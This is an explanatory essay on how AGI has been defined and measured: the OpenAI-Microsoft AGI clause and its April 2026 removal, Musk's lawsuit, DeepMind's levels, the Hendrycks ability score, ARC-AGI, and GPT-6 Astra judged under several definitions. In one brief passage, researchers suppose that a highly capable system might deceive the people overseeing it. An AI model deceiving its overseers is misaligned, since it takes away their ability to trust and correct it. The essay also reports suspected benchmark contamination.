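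Publishing the paper made sense for a research laboratory but was awkward for a company negotiating with Microsoft. WIRED's sources said that the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. The threat of a declaration was useful to OpenAI only if Microsoft believed it might happen. Suppose Microsoft expected to lose $50 billion from a declaration and thought there was a 10% chance of one. It should then have been willing to give up as much as $5 billion to remove the clause. If OpenAI published a scale on which its own best models had barely left the bottom level, Microsoft might lower its estimate to 2%, which would reduce that amount to $1 billion. Microsoft's lawyers could also quote the paper if OpenAI's board declared AGI anyway.

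OpenAI told WIRED that the "five levels" were an early attempt at terminology, not a scientific research paper. Laboratories often abandon drafts, and the reporting does not establish that OpenAI held this one back because of the contract. Still, OpenAI had something to gain from having no precise definition of AGI, whereas critics usually accuse companies of writing definitions that flatter their products.

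### Microsoft bargains for a panel

OpenAI's position weakened when it decided to restructure, because it needed Microsoft's consent. It wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose but can pay its investors without a cap. In late 2024, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI was already discussing whether to drop the AGI clause to keep Microsoft investing. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that by the middle of 2025 Microsoft was withholding its consent because it wanted the clause removed. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI could lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete the conversion by the end of the year.

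Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said during this period that a company's announcement that it had reached AGI would be meaningless "benchmark hacking". He proposed a different benchmark, growth of 10% a year in the world economy. That is several times the usual rate, and OpenAI was very unlikely to meet it while the contract lasted. Nadella had an obvious interest in choosing such a demanding test, since Microsoft had the most to lose from a declaration. But he was also making a point that critics with no stake in the matter had made for years, that a company should not assess its own results.

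OpenAI and Microsoft reached a new agreement on October 28, 2025. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft could not ask the panel to declare AGI, and would have had little reason to. The announcement left out who would choose the experts, what evidence they would consider and whether either company could appeal. It also gave no new definition, so the panel would apparently have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant. The evidence would likely have included GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work.

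Besides the panel, Microsoft gained longer and broader rights to OpenAI's models and products. These would now last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, which the 2019 exception had been meant to exclude. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It received a stake of about 27% in the restructured company, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

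OpenAI could still gain from a verified declaration. Reuters reported that it was sending about 20% of its revenue to Microsoft. On annual revenue of $30 billion, for example, the payments would be $6 billion. They would end once the panel agreed that AGI had arrived. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

Late in 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. OpenAI did not then declare AGI under the contract. A formal notice to Microsoft, unlike the podcast remark, would have needed evidence.

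### The end of the clause

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding, including a large investment from Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their agreement still held. According to the copy on Microsoft's site, the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", as does the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it. So OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, the panel would verify the claim, and the money at stake was the same as in October.

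Two months later, on April 27, the companies amended the agreement again, and the terms OpenAI (2026) published do not mention AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
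| Sale of OpenAI's products on other clouds | Limited until AGI | Allowed for all products |

OpenAI's payments would now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and notes that The Verge does too. The companies did not say explicitly that the clause had ended, but the phrase is hard to read any other way. None of the published terms depends on AGI any longer, so nobody needs to declare that it has been reached or has a contractual reason to object if someone does.

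Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the central trade, in which Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling them. In exchange for a cap on its own payments to Microsoft, OpenAI gave up the chance to end them early by declaring AGI. Both companies could now predict much better what they would owe, which was useful to OpenAI as it prepared to go public.

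The day before the amendment, Altman (2026) set out a new list of commitments for OpenAI in *Our principles*. He repeated that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity but left out the charter's definition of AGI.

AGI may still be a condition in another of OpenAI's contracts. Reuters cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. GeekWire found that Amazon's filings describe an event that would oblige Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days, but the definition of the event is redacted. If the event is achieving AGI, OpenAI has again agreed to a deal in which it would gain from saying that it had done so.

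### AGI in Musk's lawsuit

In February 2024, while OpenAI and Microsoft were bargaining over the definition of AGI, Elon Musk's *Complaint* (2024) asked a California court to rule that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, and by 2024 he owned a competitor, xAI. He argued that the board could not be trusted with the decision, because its new members lacked expertise in AI and Altman had picked them, with Microsoft's approval, after the board crisis of November 2023.

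Much of Musk's evidence consisted of test scores. GPT-4 had placed in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, and had scored 77% on a sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had called the model an early but "still incomplete" version of AGI. None of this met the contract's definition. A lawyer's paid work includes interviewing clients, establishing facts and keeping track of a case for months, and the bar exam tests little of that. Musk treated exam results as proof of general ability, as companies often do when they announce a model, but he used them against OpenAI, which had published them.

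He later dropped that suit and filed another in federal court, which went to trial in spring 2026. By then the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust. AGI came up constantly because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but The Information reported that the trial barely dealt with it directly. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from discussing the dangers of AGI in detail.

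According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman testified that Microsoft could sell OpenAI's technology only to the extent that OpenAI sold it too, by itself or with other partners. If OpenAI held a system back for safety reasons, Microsoft could not sell it either. This preserves some of the protection that the AGI exception offered in 2019, but OpenAI can now stop Microsoft from selling a dangerous system only by giving up its own sales of that system.

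On May 18 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the verdict was advisory and that the judge accepted it the same day. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The verdict was based on the time limit for suing, so it did not address what AGI means or whether OpenAI had built it.

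### Whether the definition suited the companies

The claim that OpenAI defined AGI to suit its business is weakest for the original wording. OpenAI wrote its charter more than a year before the Microsoft deal, when it had nothing to sell, so it can't have chosen the words to suit the contract. The wording did later suit a company that sells AI to employers, and it left out abilities that nobody pays for, which some rival definitions include. But a nonprofit worried about AI's effects on society also had good reason to ask when machines would be able to do most jobs.

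The case is much stronger for "sufficient AGI". The two companies tied a term for machine intelligence to the amount their investors were entitled to receive, which is very close to what Hanna and Bender describe. Yet the changes to the contract made AGI harder to reach. The 2023 version added a huge profit requirement that Microsoft had to sign off on, and the 2025 version added outside experts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has predicted the opposite, that big companies will redefine AGI by lowering the standard until their products meet it.

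This is because OpenAI would benefit from a definition it could meet early, and Microsoft from one that OpenAI could never meet. Rivalry among the computer manufacturers behind the SPEC tests had a similar effect. For six years OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI under the charter's definition, but it never did, even though by the end it had a strong financial motive. It may have held back simply because a doubtful declaration would have meant a fight with Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's money and computers.

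Microsoft's opposition protected its own interests, and nobody in the negotiations had a comparable stake in the clause's original purpose. In 2019 the companies agreed that Microsoft would not get AGI. By October 2025 Microsoft had rights to models built after AGI, and six months later the published terms no longer distinguished between models built before and after it. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to represent the public, but it was also responsible for a company that needed Microsoft's consent and Amazon's money. Critics have a stronger case about these changes than about the definition's wording, because the companies barely changed the charter's definition in eight years but removed nearly everything that depended on it.

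Mitchell's prediction may have become more likely as a result. While the clause was in force, Microsoft had reason to dispute any claim that OpenAI had built AGI, because billions of dollars were at stake. Microsoft is now a major shareholder with fixed terms, and it would probably profit if customers believed such a claim.

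## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and the definitions proposed against it

Google DeepMind published its own definition of AGI, a grid for rating AI systems, in November 2023. No company's payments depended on it. Other researchers have since proposed a score based on human intelligence tests, and some have argued that the field should give up AGI as a goal. The definitions lead to different conclusions about the leading models of 2026, mostly because they differ in which tasks count and which people a system has to outperform.

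### The grid and its principles

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI before proposing its own. It traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind and co-author of the paper, coined the term independently in 2001 to mean a machine that could do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

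Google DeepMind's grid of AGI levels has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
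| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The overall rating depends on the standard a system reaches on most tasks, so a few excellent results don't raise it. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots were competent at short essays and simple code, but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated ChatGPT and Google's Bard as "Emerging AGI", and also listed such models as competent narrow AI for the tasks they did well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mentions only the narrow rating, which makes Morris and colleagues sound more dismissive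 of chatbots than they were.

The grid is based on six principles. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so AGI needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thought. They require quality as well as range, in response to two researchers who had called chatbots AGI because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Physical tasks are optional, but a general system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. It counts as AGI once it has shown that it can do the work, even if laws or safety concerns keep anyone from using it. They read OpenAI's charter as implying actual use, since a system must be in use to produce economic value. Tests should consist of tasks people value, including artistic and social ones, even when a program can't score the answers. They prefer a series of levels to a single endpoint, like the levels engineers use for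 self-driving cars.

### What the grid leaves open

Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left open which tasks a test should include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 80 tasks out of 100 would be a competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an emerging one if it means 90%.

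The choice of comparison group can matter even more. Above the emerging level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 adults can program, and that a system programs better than 40 of those 100. It is at the 40th percentile of skilled adults, too low for the competent level. But it programs better than 940 of all 1,000 adults, which would put it at the 94th percentile, within the expert level. Morris and colleagues seem to switch between these groups. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. The 90th percentile of trained illustrators is a much higher standard, since most people can't draw well.

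According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the grid has also drawn criticism for treating every system as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. A program that can do all of a lawyer's desk work but nothing else fits neither of DeepMind's columns well, and their scale would help classify it.

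Google DeepMind's grid put Google's own chatbot, Bard, on the lowest level that counts as AI at all, and Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 revision of the paper still found no competent AGI. This is some of the better evidence against the claim that companies' definitions fit what they sell. It would be stronger if Google had run a test and published a bad result. "Emerging AGI" is also a generous name for a system that may be no better than an unskilled person, and DeepMind's own AlphaGo and AlphaFold are among the examples at the top of the column for narrow AI.

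### DeepMind's second framework

In March 2026 a DeepMind team that included Legg and Morris published a method for comparing AI systems with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and a system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

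A system would therefore get a profile of ten percentiles instead of a level. Burnell and colleagues give no overall score and no threshold for AGI. They write that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no sample of people covers everything that people can do.

They also changed the comparison group, from skilled adults to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system that beat 40 of 100 programmers would do far better against this group, most of whom can't program. This change fits quite well with Melanie Mitchell's prediction that companies would lower the standard for AGI. But the profile is stricter about breadth. A system could fail badly at a minority of tasks and still be a competent AGI on the 2023 grid, whereas a profile would show a weak faculty even if the other nine were excellent.

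Burnell and colleagues want private questions and an outside auditor to check both the tasks and the results, which would answer much of the complaint about companies evaluating their own systems. They could not yet run such an assessment because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were scarce, and the profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google was inviting outsiders to write some of these tests through a contest on Kaggle, its website for data-science competitions.

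### A score from human intelligence tests

A group led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had already published scores for real models. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims.

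Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by looking for tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at remembering stories are also good at remembering lists, for example, both tasks probably draw on a common ability. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and set 100% as the score for AGI.

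| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

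Each ability consists of smaller ones with their own weights. GPT-5's 7 for reasoning came from full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, and half marks for induction. It got no marks for working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. Both models got none of the four points available for avoiding made-up facts.

The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but the total depends heavily on them. GPT-5 scored 36 out of 40 points (90%) on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and 21 out of 60 (35%) on the other six abilities. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage and shrinking the rest in proportion would lower its total from 57% to about 51%. Some of the smaller weights also look odd, since drawing circles quickly with a mouse counts half as much as calculus.

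Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, but warn that a model scoring 90% overall and zero for memory storage would be functionally impaired by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean itself, because it lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its total to zero. That seems too harsh for a model that was plainly useful, but it shows how much the overall score depends on using an arithmetic mean.

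Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI with task descriptions and examples rather than the fixed set of questions that most benchmarks use, and they let anyone grade a model with the best tests available. A company can't easily train its model on questions that nobody has written yet, but two honest graders could give the same model different scores.

### Whether human tests work on machines

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to be correlated. An adult who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably has a good working memory in other situations. A computer can reverse a million digits with a trivial program, but this is no evidence that it could follow a complicated argument. The theory's long record with people therefore can't show that the tests measure the same abilities in machines.

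*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, treats this as an open question. It also separates the theory, which psychologists developed for other purposes, from the choices Hendrycks and colleagues made when they adapted and weighted the tests for AI. Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that human tests might lack construct validity for computers. Desai and colleagues found that AI benchmarks of the same ability often disagree, which suggests the worry was justified.

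One reply is to treat the ten abilities as a checklist. If a well-educated adult can remember next week what a colleague said today and a model cannot, the model has a gap, however its abilities are structured. This is a convincing defence of the individual results, but a checklist gives no reason to divide the score into ten equal parts. The 57% then means only that GPT-5 earned 57% of the points on this list.

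### The case against having AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that better definitions would not solve the main problem, which is that a shared word makes researchers appear to agree on a goal when they want different things. A vague goal also makes claims hard to refute. A trial can disprove a company's claim that a program will detect a certain cancer earlier, but hardly any result could prove that a model is not a step towards AGI.

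"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" uses the term "generality debt" for the habit of promising that a system will do anything, which puts off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including handling many tasks, handling many kinds of data and coping with data unlike the training examples. Work on one of these does not necessarily help with the others, and researchers who leave the word undefined can avoid saying which is worth funding.

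Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that the goal of AGI excludes people. Companies describe systems that will serve everyone and replace experts in many fields, but few of those experts or users have a say in what to build. The cost of training the largest models further limits who has a say. The researchers would rather have many specific goals, more kinds of research and more participation from the people affected.

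In an earlier taxonomy of AGI definitions, presented in 2024 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, Blili-Hamelin and others found value choices in definitions presented as technical. Legg once helped to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Someone has to choose the goals and environments before anyone can measure intelligence by this neutral-sounding definition. Leaving physical tasks out of AGI is a similar choice, which makes a tax adviser's work part of general intelligence and most of a nurse's work optional. There may be good reasons for it, such as the slow progress of robots, but no experiment could show that it is correct.

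Defenders of the goal say that governments need a common scale to prepare for more capable systems. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job losses around the expert level of their scale, and think a virtuoso system might be able to deceive the people in charge of it. They rate autonomy separately, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone, because people can choose to give a capable system little freedom. Todd argues that the human level matters in particular because a system that can do nearly everything a person can would be more like a new supply of workers than a tool, with much larger effects on the economy.

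Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a unifying goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be for climate change, and that they can't rule out a definition of AGI that avoids their objections. They credit Morris and colleagues with making the disagreements explicit, but doubt that careful definitions can compete with the hopes and fears people already attach to the term.

The defence seems right about economic planning, which needs some measure of how much human work AI can do, but it is weaker for safety. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI", systems able to cause a pandemic or attack a power grid, and note that such systems could arrive before AGI. A government that waited for AGI could act too late on both. Todd, who takes the arrival of AGI very seriously, also recommends more precise milestones, such as the automation of AI research.

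Some companies now use other terms, though these are rarely more exact. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talks of "a country of geniuses in a datacentre", and Meta named its new laboratory Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Superintelligence usually means ability far beyond that of people in almost every field, so anyone using the term still has to say which fields and which people.

### One model under four definitions

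OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, four months after AGI disappeared from its published terms with Microsoft. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had contractual consequences and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took him to mean it was a marketing term. The older definitions are more useful for judging the model, but the result depends on which one is used.

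| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Choice that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Whether physical work counts, and how often the system may fail |
| $100 billion profit condition | Not met by past earnings | Whether a profit forecast is enough |
| DeepMind's levels | At least emerging, possibly competent | Which tasks are on the list |
| Hendrycks score | No published score, probably at most 90% | Whether added memory software counts |

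OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. But mathematics and hacking make up a small part of the economy, and the charter requires AI to outperform people at *most* valuable work. Whether Astra meets that standard also depends on how reliable it must be. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours if it may fail half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time. An employer who can easily check the output might accept the lower rate, while a hospital probably would not. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, also concludes that Astra has not shown superiority at most paid work. If physical work counts, Astra falls far short of the charter's standard. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI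 did not mean to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

Whether the profit condition was met would depend on OpenAI's business as much as on Astra. In 2024 the company forecast no annual profit before 2029, so by that forecast it would have earned none of the $100 billion by the time Astra came out. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a measure because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

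On DeepMind's grid, Astra is far above the competent level in mathematics. It also seems to meet part of the requirement to learn new skills. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to complete unfamiliar games. In April 2026, Todd listed tasks at which AI was still worse than almost everyone, such as managing anything that takes more than a couple of days. Part of that list is now out of date, since Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for days on jobs that span several occupations. However, Astra does not keep what it learns, and the notation it invents for one game is gone by the next. It would probably rate as a competent AGI if the tasks tested were mostly short desk tasks, but it might still rate as an emerging one if many of them took months to learn.

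The consultancy Forrester called Astra competent in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but it used its own definition. Forrester's competent AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision. DeepMind would more likely call such a system narrow.

The website for Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability score lists results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. If Astra still scored zero for long-term memory storage but got full marks for everything else, its total would be 90%. Whether it deserves that zero depends on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such additions as workarounds that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so the same software would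 count towards its ability. Both teams took their ideas from psychology, but they disagree about whether such software is part of what is being tested.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" without defining it. Marcus called this "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but accused Marcus of moving the goalposts too, since he had helped to write the Hendrycks definition and was now using ten harder requirements from a bet. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that financial markets did not react to the announcement. Economists told her that if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth, real interest rates should reflect that.

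## ARC-AGI: a test built to measure learning rather than skill

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, is the third version of a test that François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, released in 2019. Chollet thinks a system can be very skilled without being intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation he later set up to run the test, considers automating most valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to do such work, yet the company has featured ARC-AGI in two of its biggest launches.

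### How Chollet measures intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can "buy" skill. For example, they can make a program that beats every living chess player by writing their own knowledge of chess into it or letting it practise on millions of games. The program may still be unable to learn draughts, and its results mostly reflect the engineers' effort and the amount of practice. Chollet would instead measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

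His full formula averages over every course of training a system might have had. With only one course of training for each task, it becomes

I = average over all tasks T of [ω × θ × GD / (P + E)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | The system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks |
| T | One task in that range |
| θ | The level of skill the system must reach at the task |
| ω | A weight that converts skill at the task to a common scale of value |
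| GD | Generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution that the best program for the training examples does not supply |
| P | Priors: the share of the solution that the system had before training |
| E | Experience: the relevant new information the system received in training, relative to the length of the solution |

The "solution" is the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at one task, with ω × θ equal to 1, GD equal to 0.5 and P equal to 0.1. The first needed 0.4 units of experience, so its score is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. The second needed 1.9 units and scores 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. They are equally skilled, but the first is four times as intelligent by this measure. (E can exceed 1 because information that a system fails to absorb counts again the next time.)

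Nobody can calculate these scores, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program for a task. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their weights, as with Legg's definition. Chollet did not present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

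### A puzzle from the first version

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is designed to limit the role of priors and experience rather than measure them. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another.

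Suppose the first pair shows a blue square outline on a black background, and the space inside it turns yellow. The rule might be to colour the inside of every blue shape. In the second pair there are two blue outlines, one with a gap in its side, and only the complete one turns yellow inside. So the rule must be that yellow fills any space enclosed by blue. The test grid has three outlines of new sizes, one open on the left, and the solver must get every cell right.

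Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The program that won a 2020 contest solved only about 20%, by searching through combinations of hand-written steps, and GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 5% in 2024. That year Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize contest with more than $1 million in prizes. The winning program scored 53.5%, and its main advance was to keep training on each new puzzle's examples during the test.

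### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3 passed that score in December 2024, and ARC Prize presented the result alongside Sam Altman at OpenAI's launch event. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles with six attempts sampled per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, had reached 32% at most, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

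The cost is less certain, because o3 was not yet on sale and ARC Prize had to use other models' prices. Its current figures are $26 a puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 a puzzle for the larger, which brings the larger run to $456,000. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation's paper on the next version of the test, gives $200 and $20,000 a puzzle. Paying a person cost about $5 a puzzle. ARC Prize's leaderboard allowed at most $10,000 per run. The smaller run took first place at $26 a puzzle, but at $200 it would have cost $20,000 and been ineligible.

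People also disagreed about what the score showed. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. In Chollet's formula, this training counts as experience, which lowers the intelligence a given score implies. But ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, so using them broke no rule. ARC Prize also noted that a large combination of contest entries that used little computing power could score 81%. The smaller run therefore scored lower than specialised programs could together, but it was new for a model built for general use to come so close.

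ARC Prize called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" but not AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find easy. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, quoted in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, was also impressed but cautioned that outsiders knew too little about how the model worked. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one that set the record.

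### Harder puzzles, then games

ARC Prize has released two more versions since then.

| Version | Task | Early scores | Later high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% (2020 contest) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several rules or steps combined | 0% to 1.3% (company models) | 91.25% (contest, December 2026) |
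| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | 0.1% to 0.5% (company models) | 81.2% in the standard set-up, 100% with a company's own memory features (December 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids, but people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. eWeek listed early scores of 1.3% or less for models from Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. According to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by the end of 2025, at $2.20 a puzzle. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest's first Grand Prize in December 2026 with a score of 91.25%. Contest entries run without internet access, which protects the hidden puzzles but excludes models that companies offer only online.

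ARC Prize came to suspect that companies were training models specifically to do well on its puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports evidence from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles use numbers to stand for colours, and the model's reasoning correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. This is good evidence that Google's training data contained ARC puzzles, but the foundation leaves open whether Google included them on purpose.

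The third version was a response to this problem. Its 135 games are played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys and a pointer but no instructions, so it must discover both the rules and the goal. Only 25 games are public, and ARC Prize made the hidden ones harder than these and deliberately different from them.

A model's score on each level is (h / a)², where a is the number of moves it made and h is a human baseline. The credit for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels have more weight. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first two of five levels, takes twice as many moves on the third and four times as many on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. With weights of 1 to 5, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 27%, even though it finished four of the five levels.

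At launch, Anthropic's best model scored 0.5%, Google's 0.4%, OpenAI's 0.2% and xAI's 0.1%. The formula is harsh, but the main reason for these scores must be that the models left most levels unfinished. ARC Prize stopped a model after about five times the human number of moves, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would still have scored about 4%.

The foundation contrasts such scores with its finding that people can solve 100% of the games. That figure is for the testers as a group, since a game qualified if two of the ten people who tried it finished it, and h comes only from people who completed the level. A typical person would score less.

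### The dispute over memory

At launch, ARC Prize refused to count scores from models that used a harness, which is added software written for the games. In one trial, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with a harness mainly measure its designers' ingenuity. That conclusion may be too strong, since the first game was apparently not one of the three the team had built the harness for.

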